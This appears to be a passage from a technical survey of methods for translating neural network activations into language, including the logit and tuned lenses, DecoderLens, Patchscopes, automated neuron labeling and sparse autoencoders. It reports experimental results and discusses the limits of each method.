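The encoder's output in any sequence-to-sequence model is a sort of message to the decoder, so belief matching should apply there too, and the translation would describe what the vector conveys about the input. If the activation from the Dallas prompt encoded Texas but no longer Dallas, the matching belief would be spread over prompts about Dallas, Houston and other Texan cities, and the best phrase would be something like "a place in Texas". Belief matching treats anything in the vector that carries no information about the input as meaningless, whereas the reconstruction methods of 2026 penalize a description for losing it.

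Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, tested a version of the idea on an encoder-decoder. In their game, the speaker sees up to 20 objects with various attributes and has to tell the listener which belong to a target set. The encoder takes the objects and the target set and outputs a vector of 64 numbers. The decoder takes this vector and the objects, but not the target set, and predicts whether each object belongs. After training on randomly generated scenes, with no language involved, the model made almost no mistakes.

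For comparison, Andreas and Klein used 4,170 descriptions that people had written for 273 such scenes, for example "all green objects that are not a triangle". Each description came with a logical form, a formula that a program can apply to any scene.

One might call a vector and a description equivalent if they select the same objects. But in the original scene every accurate description selects the same objects, namely the target set, so agreement there says nothing about meaning. If the target is a single green square, "green", "square" and "the leftmost one" may all be correct. Andreas and Klein therefore kept the message and changed the scene. They gave the decoder the same vector $f$ together with many other scenes $W_i$ and recorded which objects it selected, then applied the logical form $e$ to the same scenes. This gives two tables,

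$$\mathrm{rep}(f) = \{[\![f]\!]_{W_i}\} \qquad \mathrm{rep}(e) = \{[\![e]\!]_{W_i}\}$$

where the double brackets stand for the set of objects that the message picks out in a scene. Philosophers call this the denotation of an expression. If the tables are identical, the vector and the formula agree about every object in every sampled scene, and Andreas and Klein treat them as having the same meaning.

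The decoder's choices agreed with the human descriptions on 92% of individual objects and 63% of whole scenes, and the entire table was identical for 35% of messages. Chance would give agreement on 50% of objects and almost no whole scenes. A stronger baseline, which accepts only exact copies of the original targets, agreed on 74% of objects but only 5% of tables. In about a third of cases, the network had therefore generalized from the target set exactly as people did, although it had never received any human language.

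This test is stronger than a probe in one way, because it uses the model's own decoder to interpret the vector. A property that a probe could detect but the decoder didn't use would not affect the table. But the test needs a decoder that can apply a vector to a new scene. A translation model's decoder can't do this, because given a vector for "the green witch arrived", it only produces Spanish.

### Negation as a linear map

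Once some vectors have known meanings, one can ask whether their arrangement follows any rules. Andreas and Klein looked for pairs of vectors $f$ and $f'$ whose tables matched a formula and its negation, for example "green" and "not green". They then searched for a single table of weights $N$ that turns the first member of each pair into the second:

$$\hat N = \arg\min_N \sum \lVert Nf - f' \rVert^2$$

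Such a map would fail on new examples if the network stored each rule at an arbitrary point in space. The researchers applied $\hat N$ to new vectors with known formulas and gave the results to the decoder. The decoder's behavior matched the negated formula on 97% of objects, 81% of scenes and 45% of complete tables. A lower score for tables is expected, because a table covers many scenes and a single wrong object makes the whole table count as wrong. In a plot of the vectors' main directions of variation, negation looked roughly like a reflection through a central point.

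Andreas and Klein also fitted maps for "or" and "and", which combine two vectors into a third. The map for "or" agreed with the predictions on 92% of objects but only 19% of tables, and the map for "and" on 90% of objects but only 37% of tables. The 90% for "and" is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rule that accepts only exact copies of the targets got 81% of those objects right.

Unlike most probing results, the negation result is causal, because changing the vector changed the model's decisions as predicted. But it applies only to vectors that already matched a logical form exactly, and these may have been the most orderly to begin with. Andreas and Klein also didn't test nested operations such as "not (green or square)", so it is still unclear how far this structure resembles a grammar.

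### Rebuilding a vector from symbols

Matching a vector to a whole phrase does not explain how the vector is built. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) tried to rebuild entire encoder vectors from symbols. They used an older scheme, the tensor product representation, which describes a sequence as a set of fillers in roles. In the sequence 5, 2, 4, the fillers 5, 2 and 4 have the roles "first", "second" and "third". Each filler gets a vector $f_i$ and each role a vector $r_i$. Their tensor product $f_i \otimes r_i$ is a table of every number in $f_i$ multiplied by every number in $r_i$. The sum of these tables represents the sequence and preserves the position of each digit, so the reversed sequence 4, 2, 5 has a different sum even though its digits and roles are the same.

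To analyze a trained encoder, McCoy and colleagues choose a set of roles and then learn the filler vectors, the role vectors and a final linear map $M$ so that

$$M\Big(\mathrm{flatten}\big(\textstyle\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\big)\Big)$$

comes as close as possible to the encoder's own vector. "Flatten" just means writing the table out as one long list. They then remove the original encoder, feed the rebuilt vectors to the unchanged decoder, and count how often it still gives the correct output. They call this the substitution accuracy.

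They trained recurrent encoder-decoders on sequences of up to six digits, with four different tasks. The roles could number the positions from the left, from the right, or from both ends at once. In a fourth scheme all digits had the same role, which preserves the digits but not their order. The substitution accuracies were:

| Task | From the left | From the right | From both ends | No order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
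| Copy the sequence | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reverse it | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sort the digits | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Alternate digits from the two ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The encoders kept the information that the task required. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and the sorting model's vectors were almost as easy to rebuild without that order. For the other tasks, a short formula with no recurrence could replace the encoder nearly perfectly. McCoy and colleagues also combined different kinds of encoders and decoders, and found that the decoder's type mattered more than the encoder's for which roles the encoder learned.

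McCoy and colleagues got different results for sentences when they fitted the same kind of decomposition to four published sentence encoders, trained on tasks such as predicting the sentiment of film reviews or whether one sentence implies another. In most cases, ignoring word order made the approximation only slightly worse. Some structure did appear in carefully built comparisons, such as whether the difference between "I see now" and "I see" equals the difference between "you know now" and "you know". McCoy and colleagues conjecture that these vectors are mostly a bag of words with incomplete structural information added, but allow that the encoders may have used roles nobody had thought to try.

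That possibility is a problem here, as it is for probes, because a researcher must choose the roles in advance. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) removed this requirement. Their system starts with 50 roles that have no assigned meaning. A recurrent network learns to assign a role to each word, and a penalty discourages mixtures of roles. They applied the system to an encoder-decoder trained on SCAN, an artificial task that turns commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left" becomes two left turns and a jump.

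The model got 98.47% of new commands right. With vectors rebuilt from the learned roles, its decoder still got 94.83% right. The best hand-made role scheme reached 44.00%, and numbering the words from the left reached 6.68%. The encoder had a clear structure that none of the researchers' hand-made schemes captured.

The learned roles come without names, so Soulos and colleagues had to work out what they meant by reading many examples. Role 30 was assigned only to the word "and". Role 17 occurred only in commands with "after". In those commands, the last word before "after" always had role 8, and the last word of the command had role 46. These last words are where "twice" or "thrice" appears, so the decoder needs them to determine how often to repeat an action. Soulos and colleagues wrote these observations as explicit rules, which predicted all the roles correctly in 98.7% of new commands.

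They also checked that the parts of the vector do what the description implies. Starting from the vector for "jump opposite left", they subtracted the part for "opposite" and added the part for "around" in the same role. The decoder then produced the actions for "jump around left". Several such replacements in a row usually worked too. The description specifies what each part of the vector contributes and correctly predicts the effect of changing it, so it meets a demanding standard for an explanation.

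It works because SCAN follows strict rules. On the same four sentence encoders that McCoy and colleagues studied, the learned roles usually gave a closer fit than hand-made ones, but Soulos and colleagues found no evidence that the encoders represent sentences compositionally. They left out transformers because their method needs a single vector for the whole input, and a transformer has one for every position. The fillers are also the words of the input, which limits the method's use for translating a model's intermediate conclusions. A decomposition of the Dallas prompt would have parts for "Dallas" and "capital" but none for "Texas".

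### Treating the whole mapping as a language

Linguists often describe a language as a system, by how regularly it pairs meanings with forms, without translating any particular sentence. Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, measured the encoder of a small encoder-decoder transformer in this way. Their approach divides the range of each number in the vectors into equal intervals, so that every vector becomes a string of symbols, one for each dimension. From the share of vectors $p(V_{dn})$ that fall into interval $n$ of dimension $d$, they compute an average entropy,

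$$H(V) = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d} \sum_{n} p(V_{dn}) \log p(V_{dn})$$

which is high if the vectors spread evenly over the available range and low if they bunch together. After rescaling, 1 means an even spread. They call this quantity information, and it tells how much of the space the model uses.

They then repeat the calculation for the vectors of one word at a time. The average result is the variation, which is high if a word's vector depends heavily on the sentence. Information minus variation is the regularity, or how much one learns about a vector by knowing its word. A fourth measure, disentanglement, is high if the vectors of different words occupy separate regions. All four measures also work with parts of speech or pairs of neighboring words instead of single words.

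On a dataset that pairs questions about films with database queries, the medium-sized model ended with an information of 0.953 and a variation of 0.900 for words, which gives a regularity of 0.053. By this measure, knowing the word does little to help predict any single number in its vector, though 128 such numbers together could still identify the word.

Conklin and Smith also tracked these measures through training. In the first 1,000 steps, words and parts of speech became more regular and more separate, while the model learned to handle its training data almost perfectly. Over a much longer second phase, the vectors slowly became more compressed and the contexts of a word became easier to tell apart. Performance on deliberately unfamiliar combinations began to improve only about 10,000 steps after performance on ordinary data had peaked, and it remained poor, at 7.6% on the film questions.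 Across ten runs of the same model, those with more separate word pairs generalized better, with a correlation of 0.65. Ten runs is a small sample, however, and the corresponding result for the regularity of word pairs narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

The measures may also partly reflect the choice of axes. Conklin and Smith's estimate treats each dimension separately, so rotating the space would generally change the result, even if the rest of the model were adjusted to behave identically. They describe the estimate as unaffected by linear transformations, which is true of changes in scale but not, in general, of rotations.

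## 2020–2024: Reading hidden states through the model's own decoder

Andreas and Klein used a model's own decoder to interpret its vectors, but their decoder could only pick out objects. A language model ends every step by turning a vector into words. From 2020 on, researchers used this same operation to translate vectors from earlier in the computation. This requires little or no training and no labels or phrases prepared in advance. But the model learned the operation for its final vectors, and translations of earlier ones can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

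### The logit lens

A language model predicts its next token by multiplying the last residual-stream vector by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Each row gives one token's score, or logit, to which the model applies softmax. Since the residual stream is a sum, the last vector equals the vector after layer $l$ plus whatever the remaining layers add:

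$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(h_l + o_{l+1} + \cdots + o_L)\big)$$

where $N$ rescales the vector. The logit lens, which first appeared in a blog post in 2020, leaves out the later additions:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(h_l)\big)$$

This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer $l$. There is some reason to expect sensible results, because all the layers add to the same vector and so tend to use the same directions for the same things, although this isn't guaranteed.

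In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) prompted GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland, after giving Paris as the capital of France. They applied the logit lens at the last position. In the first several layers, neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw" ranked near the top. "Poland" then rose, and was the most likely token at layer 18 and after the attention step of layer 19. When that layer's feed-forward network added its output, "Warsaw" moved into first place and stayed there through the remaining layers.

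This suggests that the layer-19 network adds something like "replace the country with its capital". Merullo and colleagues tested this by inserting the same vector into a nonsense prompt that repeated "table mug free China", and "Beijing" became the top-ranked word. Across all the countries, the correct capital rose on average from about 10th place to 3rd, but it came first only 21.3% of the time, and the insertion had no real effect in about 37% of cases. So the reading led to a correct but incomplete prediction about the mechanism.

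In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 four French words with Chinese translations, followed by "fleur", and the model correctly answered "花". When they applied the logit lens, some of the middle layers decoded to the English word "flower". Unlike "Poland", "flower" was not in the prompt, which contained no English.

The pattern was similar across 353 such prompts. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese nor the English word had noticeable probability. The entropy was about 14 bits, out of a maximum of about 15 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the lens spread probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. Around the middle layers, the English word's probability rose sharply. It then declined, and the Chinese word's probability rose steeply in the last five layers.

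Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers represent a concept, and that the vectors for concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They favor this over the more obvious explanation, that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese. The logit lens alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because it returns tokens whatever the vector represents. The bias toward English also depends on the model. According to *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), Aya-23-35B, which had more multilingual training, showed less of it than Gemma-2-27b.

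### A correction for each layer

The logit lens works worse on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. The lens also systematically favored certain tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, whereas the average final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

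One cause is that the later layers' additions don't average out to zero, so leaving them out shifts the result. Another is that the same information may lie along different directions in different layers, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. Their tuned lens corrects for both before it applies the output matrix:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

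Each layer gets its own matrix $A_l$ and constant vector $b_l$. The model stays frozen, and training adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final one. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. Belrose and colleagues also removed the directions the tuned lens relied on most, and found that these tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output too.

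The correction is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the correct answer, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts the model doesn't know. This avoids one of the problems with probes. But the same target is a reason not to use the tuned lens to find intermediate conclusions. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because it would be trained to turn "flower" into "花". On the Dallas prompt, training would likewise reward "Austin" at every layer and never "Texas". Although the tuned lens predicts the model's output more accurately, it isn't necessarily a better translation of what the vector currently encodes.

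### DecoderLens

Neither lens can read an encoder, because no residual stream runs from the encoder into the decoder. The decoder instead uses attention to draw on the vectors from the encoder's last layer. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, simply gave it the vectors from an earlier layer. If the encoder has $n$ layers and $f$ is the normalization that usually follows them, the ordinary model and the lens are

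$$\mathcal{M}(w) = \mathrm{Dec}\big(f(\mathrm{Enc}(w)_n)\big) \qquad \mathrm{DecoderLens}(w,i) = \mathrm{Dec}\big(f(\mathrm{Enc}(w)_i)\big)$$

This method needs no training, and it can produce a full sentence because the whole decoder runs. The decoder receives the vectors for all input positions together, so the sentence describes a layer's representation of the entire input rather than one activation.

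Langedijk and colleagues applied this to NLLB-600M, a translation model for over 200 languages. One of the test sentences was "In late 2017, Siminoff appeared on shopping television channel QVC." These are some of the French outputs, put back into English:

| Encoder layer | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | In television, it is possible to take a break in the conversation. |
| 4 | In 2017, the television channel of television was put up for sale. |
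| 5 | In 2017, Siminoff appeared on the television channel QVC. |
| 7 | In 2017, Siminoff appeared on the shopping television channel QVC. |
| 11 | In late 2017, Siminoff appeared on the shopping television channel QVC. |

The first output was fluent French that shared only the topic of television with the source. The layer 4 output described the channel as being for sale, apparently a misinterpretation of "shopping". The main statement was correct at layer 5, and later layers added details. Over 1,012 sentences, quality rose quickly about halfway through the encoder for translation between English and Italian, French or Dutch. The same happened from Xhosa and Zulu into English, but not from English into those two languages. Outputs from earlier layers also followed the word order of the source more closely.

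The clearest evidence about subtasks comes from a small model that Langedijk and colleagues trained on logic. It receives a formula and outputs values for the variables that make the formula true. For "not $d$ xor not $a$", exactly one of the two parts must be true. Layer 3 gave false for both $a$ and $d$, as if each negated variable stood alone. Layer 4 correctly gave false for $a$ and true for $d$. In general, layer 3 could solve formulas that only join variables with "and", where each variable can be settled alone. It couldn't solve those with "xor", and in 87% of cases it handled at least one part of the formula by considering each variable separately. Formulas whose parts depended on each other were still difficult at layer 4.

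Results for speech recognition were similar. Langedijk and colleagues gave Whisper-medium, a speech model with a 24-layer encoder, a recording about turning off gadgets that are not in use, and had the decoder read individual encoder layers. The decoder produced nothing from layers 1 to 7, "tornado" from layer 9, and a fluent sentence about new technology from layer 10. From layer 15 onward, the transcription was correct except that it described the gadgets as "not news", an error that disappeared at layer 21. Across nine languages, the information needed to transcribe speech was available in earlier layers than the information needed to translate it.

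Factual questions gave less orderly results. Langedijk and colleagues asked three sizes of Flan-T5 for the capitals of 193 countries. When the prompts used normal capitalization, some middle layer always did better than the final one. For Colombia, the 3-billion-parameter version gave the correct answer from layer 12, a statement that Colombians are very friendly from layer 16, "Buenos Aires" from layer 19, and "bogota" again at layer 24. With lowercase prompts, the final layer was best. Langedijk and colleagues suspect this is because the tokenizer splits most lowercase country names into pieces, which the encoder must first combine.

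It isn't clear that the encoder had found Bogotá at layer 12, because the decoder also stores facts and may have supplied the capital once the representation indicated that the question was about Colombia. A decoder can contribute a lot by itself. The logic model's decoder listed variables and truth values in the right order even when it received random noise. Bad outputs are as ambiguous as low probe scores, since Whisper's early layers may have held the necessary information in a form the decoder couldn't use. Langedijk and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that their method doesn't reveal how a layer solves a subtask. The results are therefore good evidence of when the decoder can read an answer, but much weaker evidence of when the encoder first computes it.

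*Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024) describes Diffusion Lens, a similar method for image generators that feeds the outputs of earlier text encoder layers to the part that draws the picture. Images from early layers already showed common animals such as kangaroos, but the dik-dik, a small antelope, took shape only gradually.

### Moving a state into another prompt

One can also choose what to ask about a vector. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, run a model on a source prompt and save one activation. They then run a second prompt that contains a placeholder, overwrite the placeholder's vector with the saved one at some layer, and let the model continue:

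$$\bar h^{\,l^*}_{i^*} \leftarrow f(h^{\,l}_i)$$

Here $l$ and $i$ are the layer and position in the source prompt, and $l^*$ and $i^*$ are those in the second prompt. The function $f$ can leave the vector unchanged. In this framework, the logit lens amounts to moving a vector unchanged into the last layer, and the tuned lens amounts to applying a learned $f$ before moving it there. The second prompt can also run on a different model, so a larger model can describe the states of a smaller one.

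To get descriptions, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a second prompt that lists a few names, each with a short description, and ends with the placeholder. They saved the activation from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B. The first two layers gave "Country in the United Kingdom", so at that point the activation reflected only "Wales". Layer 4 gave a title for female sovereigns and queens consort, and layer 5 gave the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. Layer 6 gave Diana herself, with her dates and a remark on her beauty and humanitarian work. These descriptions reveal much more about the early layers than the logit lens usually does.

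Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared patching with probes on twelve kinds of facts, using prompts such as "The largest city in x". Patching was significantly more accurate on six, comparable on five and worse on one. On company CEOs, it scored 47.8% and the probe 5.0%. But the test conditions favored patching. Its answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens for any choice of $l^*$, whereas the probe made only one prediction, and half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing the probe.

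Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) independently developed nearly the same method in *SelfIE*. Their prompt asks LLaMA-2-70B-Chat to summarize a message, but five placeholders replace the message, and each receives the saved activation. In one test, the model read about events in a text-based game, and the researchers took the activation at the last mention of an object. They then asked which of two states the object was in, and report recovering 60% to 80% of this information, depending on the layer. This was about as good as a linear probe trained on 100 examples, but it is a modest result because random guesses would be right half the time.

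### Whose knowledge is it?

The description of Diana at layer 6 mentions her humanitarian work. The activation may have encoded that, or it may have encoded only who she was, in which case the layers after the insertion added the rest. The same applies to the CEOs. If the activation for a company encodes just its name, a model that continues "The CEO of x is" can retrieve the answer from its weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues concede that computation after the insertion can add information, but they point out that nothing more can leak in from the source prompt, because the second prompt doesn't contain it. Later studies examined separately whether such readings contain information beyond what is in the input text.

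Chen and colleagues noticed a related problem. If a state yields "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", it may have encoded only Mount Everest, with the model simply continuing the sentence. They therefore score each token $t_i$ by how much the inserted activation $h$ raises its probability, given the prompt $I$ and the tokens already written:

$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = p(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - p(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

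"Tourist" would get a low score if the preceding words made it just as likely without the activation. This filter is useful, but it can't solve the CEO problem, because inserting the activation for Microsoft would make the name of its CEO far more likely even if the activation encoded only "Microsoft".

Familiar word associations can also override what the inserted state encodes, according to a finding cited in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026). For example, if a prompt described a blue banana, the reading might still be "yellow". Goswami and Bompilwar note that it is hard to tell whether a nonsensical result is the fault of the source model, the reading model or the prompt. They suggest trying several reading models, although models with similar training could easily share associations.

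### From single tokens to phrases

The logit lens and the tuned lens avoid much of this guesswork because they generate no text, but they return only single tokens. Gong and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model should represent "black hole" as an intermediate step. At layer 24, a token lens ranked "black" eighth, but that token could equally have been part of "black coffee".

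Their method, Concept Lens, first has the model complete each highly ranked token into a phrase, given the original prompt. The model can produce "black hole" from the prompt alone, so a phrase's presence on this list is not evidence about the activation. The second step therefore compares each phrase with the activation. It places the phrase in a fixed text that asks the model to remember a concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. It subtracts the usual values from the model's activations during the sentence about Paris and averages the results into a vector for the phrase. It then ranks phrases and single tokens together by how closely their directions match the original activation.

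Gong and colleagues tested this on five models with 2,400 prompts that each hinted at an unstated concept. They built Concept Lens on the J-lens, a 2026 token lens that estimates how changing an activation affects later output on average. The right phrase reached the top ten in at least one of the middle layers for 36.6% of prompts, compared with 21.7% for a method using a fixed list of concepts. Most failures occurred because the right phrase was never among the candidates. When the researchers added it, the success rate was between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model.

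Replacing the J-lens with the R-lens raised success to 54.5%. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026, *R-Lens*) designed the R-lens because J-lens readings from early layers were often noise. The J-lens also may not suit every model. In *J-Lens*, a replication attempt on GPT-2, the plain logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one.

Gong and colleagues admit that their prompts imply a concept but don't guarantee that the model represents it. But they tested the phrase vectors causally, by removing one concept from an activation and adding another. The answer that fits the new concept then entered the model's top ten in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials, depending on the model and the lens. With random directions, this happened in less than 5% of trials.

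## 2022–2025: Splitting activations into features and naming each one

Patchscopes and SelfIE produce a new text for every activation. Another approach is to split the model into units, such as single neurons, and write one label for each. A reader can then translate any activation by listing its active units and their labels. Unlike probing, this doesn't require choosing in advance which properties to look for. Each label is also meant to hold for every input, so researchers can test it on texts that weren't used to write it.

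### Labels for neurons

The method began with image models, where earlier techniques had picked each neuron's label from a fixed list of concepts. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, generated free descriptions instead, using a procedure called MILAN. For each neuron, MILAN collects the 15 images that activate it most and marks the regions responsible. If $E$ is this set of regions, the label is the description $d$ that maximizes

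$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term favors descriptions that a person would likely write for these regions. The second, with $\lambda = 0.2$, penalizes phrases that people write for all kinds of neurons. Both probabilities come from small networks trained on 60,000 human descriptions of 20,000 neurons. One neuron in the paper responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone, a pattern that no single-word label could express.

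On an image classifier whose neurons were absent from MILAN's training data, MILAN's labels scored 0.38 for similarity to human descriptions, where 1 is a perfect match, while a method that chose labels from a fixed list scored 0.24. Some of MILAN's labels were clearly wrong, such as "noodle dishes" for a neuron that people associated with yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects.

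Hernandez and colleagues got better evidence from a practical test. They trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner, and tested it on photographs with random class names. It classified 58.8% correctly. MILAN's labels mentioned text for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined, and removing 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Removing neurons without regard to their labels raised it by less than one point.

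Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, describe the steps. For each neuron, the procedure runs 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and shows GPT-4 the 20 that activate the neuron most. GPT-4 writes a short explanation of what they have in common. A simulator, also GPT-4, then receives only the explanation and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. If $a_i$ is the real activation at token $i$ and $s_i$ the predicted one, the score is their correlation:

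$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(s_i - \mu_s)}{\sigma_a \sigma_s}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction unrelated to the neuron scores about 0.

Bills and colleagues also had a causal score. They put the simulated activations into the running model in place of the real ones and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. Calling this change $D_{\mathrm{sim}}$, and the change from using the neuron's average activation instead $D_{\mathrm{mean}}$, the score is

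$$1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{sim}}}{D_{\mathrm{mean}}}$$

This is 1 if the substitution makes no difference to the output. It was expensive to compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation.

Over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. The average in layer 10 was 0.147. The explanations also describe only the inputs that activate a neuron. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on periods would get the same label whether it causes the model to capitalize the next word or counts sentences.

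In another experiment, Bills and colleagues started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulated activations better, and repeated the process. The average score rose to 0.718. This suggests single neurons were the wrong units, although a search for easily described directions may find some that the model hardly uses.

### Testing the labels

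Even high-scoring explanations were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) sampled 300 of the neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. It treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. Only 64% of the test phrases that fit an explanation activated the neuron (precision), and only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fit the explanation (recall). A neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

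The high scores were possible because Bills and colleagues computed them on only ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong for "2001", but the score reveals this only if "2001" appears in one of the random texts. If a share $p$ of all texts contain it, the chance is

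$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

or about half a percent if one text in a thousand contains it. Otherwise the label can get a perfect score with a precision of 50%.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, later tested 18 such scores by randomly removing half the correct concept labels or adding extra ones, to see whether the score would fall. Correlation passed, but it failed when calculated on a mixture of top and random texts, so the problem was the choice of texts rather than the formula. Many other scores failed too. Suppose a neuron is active on dogs and cats but not on bears, monkeys or flamingos. Recall alone gives a perfect score to "animal", which is too broad, and precision alone gives one to "dog", which is too narrow. A score has to penalize both errors to single out "pet".

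Huang and colleagues also ran a causal test. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. They replaced the values of neurons whose labels mention numbers with the values from "The year after 2000 is" and checked whether the answer became 2001. On most such tasks, replacing the values of neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels had no more effect than replacing those of random neurons. Neurons labeled as numerical had somewhat more effect. But neurons selected by how closely their activations followed the concept had a much larger effect, so selecting by label had missed useful neurons. Huang and colleagues never found a task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behavior.

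### From neurons to sparse features

A model needs to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does this by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Each neuron then contributes to many directions and so responds to many concepts. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

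A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give its standard form. For an activation $h$, it computes an amount $z_j$ for each of its features and then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of their directions $d_j$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) \qquad \hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

In the version they use, $\sigma$ sets every amount below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. There are many more features than numbers in $h$. Training minimizes

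$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of features with a nonzero amount. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild the same activation from endless combinations of directions, and there would be no reason to prefer one that made sense to people.

Suppose that the activation from the Dallas prompt had only four numbers, (4.0, 4.8, 3.0, 0.8), and that the SAE had six features. Three of them are active:

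| Feature | Amount | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | (4.0, 3.0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 3 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1.8, 2.4, 0) |
| 3 | 1 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |

The contributions add up to the original activation, so the error is zero and the loss is $3\lambda$. The second number, 4.8, would be hard to interpret by itself because it combines 3.0 from feature 1 with 1.8 from feature 2. If the SAE dropped feature 3 and kept the other amounts, the squared error would be 1 and the loss would be $1 + 2\lambda$. This is lower than $3\lambda$ whenever $\lambda$ is above 1, so a strong penalty would remove the weakest feature from the description even though it was present in the activation.

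Researchers usually name the features with the procedure that Bills and colleagues used for neurons. If feature 1 is strongest on texts about Houston, Austin and the Alamo, a language model might call it "Texas". It might call features 2 and 3 "capital cities" and "end of a question". The activation then translates to "Texas 5, capital cities 3, end of a question 1".

Labels for SAE features have the same problems as earlier labels. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for which the label "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Some early work on SAEs also scored labels on the same mixture of top and random texts. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that SAEs also rely on the assumptions that concepts combine by addition and that the model naturally uses few of them at a time. An SAE still returns a list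 of features if either assumption is false.

### Against plain probes

There is no ground truth for features either, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for indirect evidence (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025). They argue that if an SAE has found the concepts a model really uses, it should help with some practical task, and they chose probing. An SAE computes its features from the activation, so it can't add information, but it might make a property easier to learn from few or poor examples.

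They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page, and used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model. For each task, they built an SAE probe by selecting the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and training a linear classifier on them. They compared it with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including a linear probe and an MLP.

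If researchers try enough SAEs, one will beat the baseline on some task by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, then tested it on new data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Under ordinary conditions, with SAE probes included, they picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks and got slightly worse results overall than without them.

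SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement even in the harder conditions where SAEs had seemed most promising, such as having as few as two training examples, only 5% of the data in one class, or up to half of the training labels flipped. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in language, they often did worse than a linear probe.

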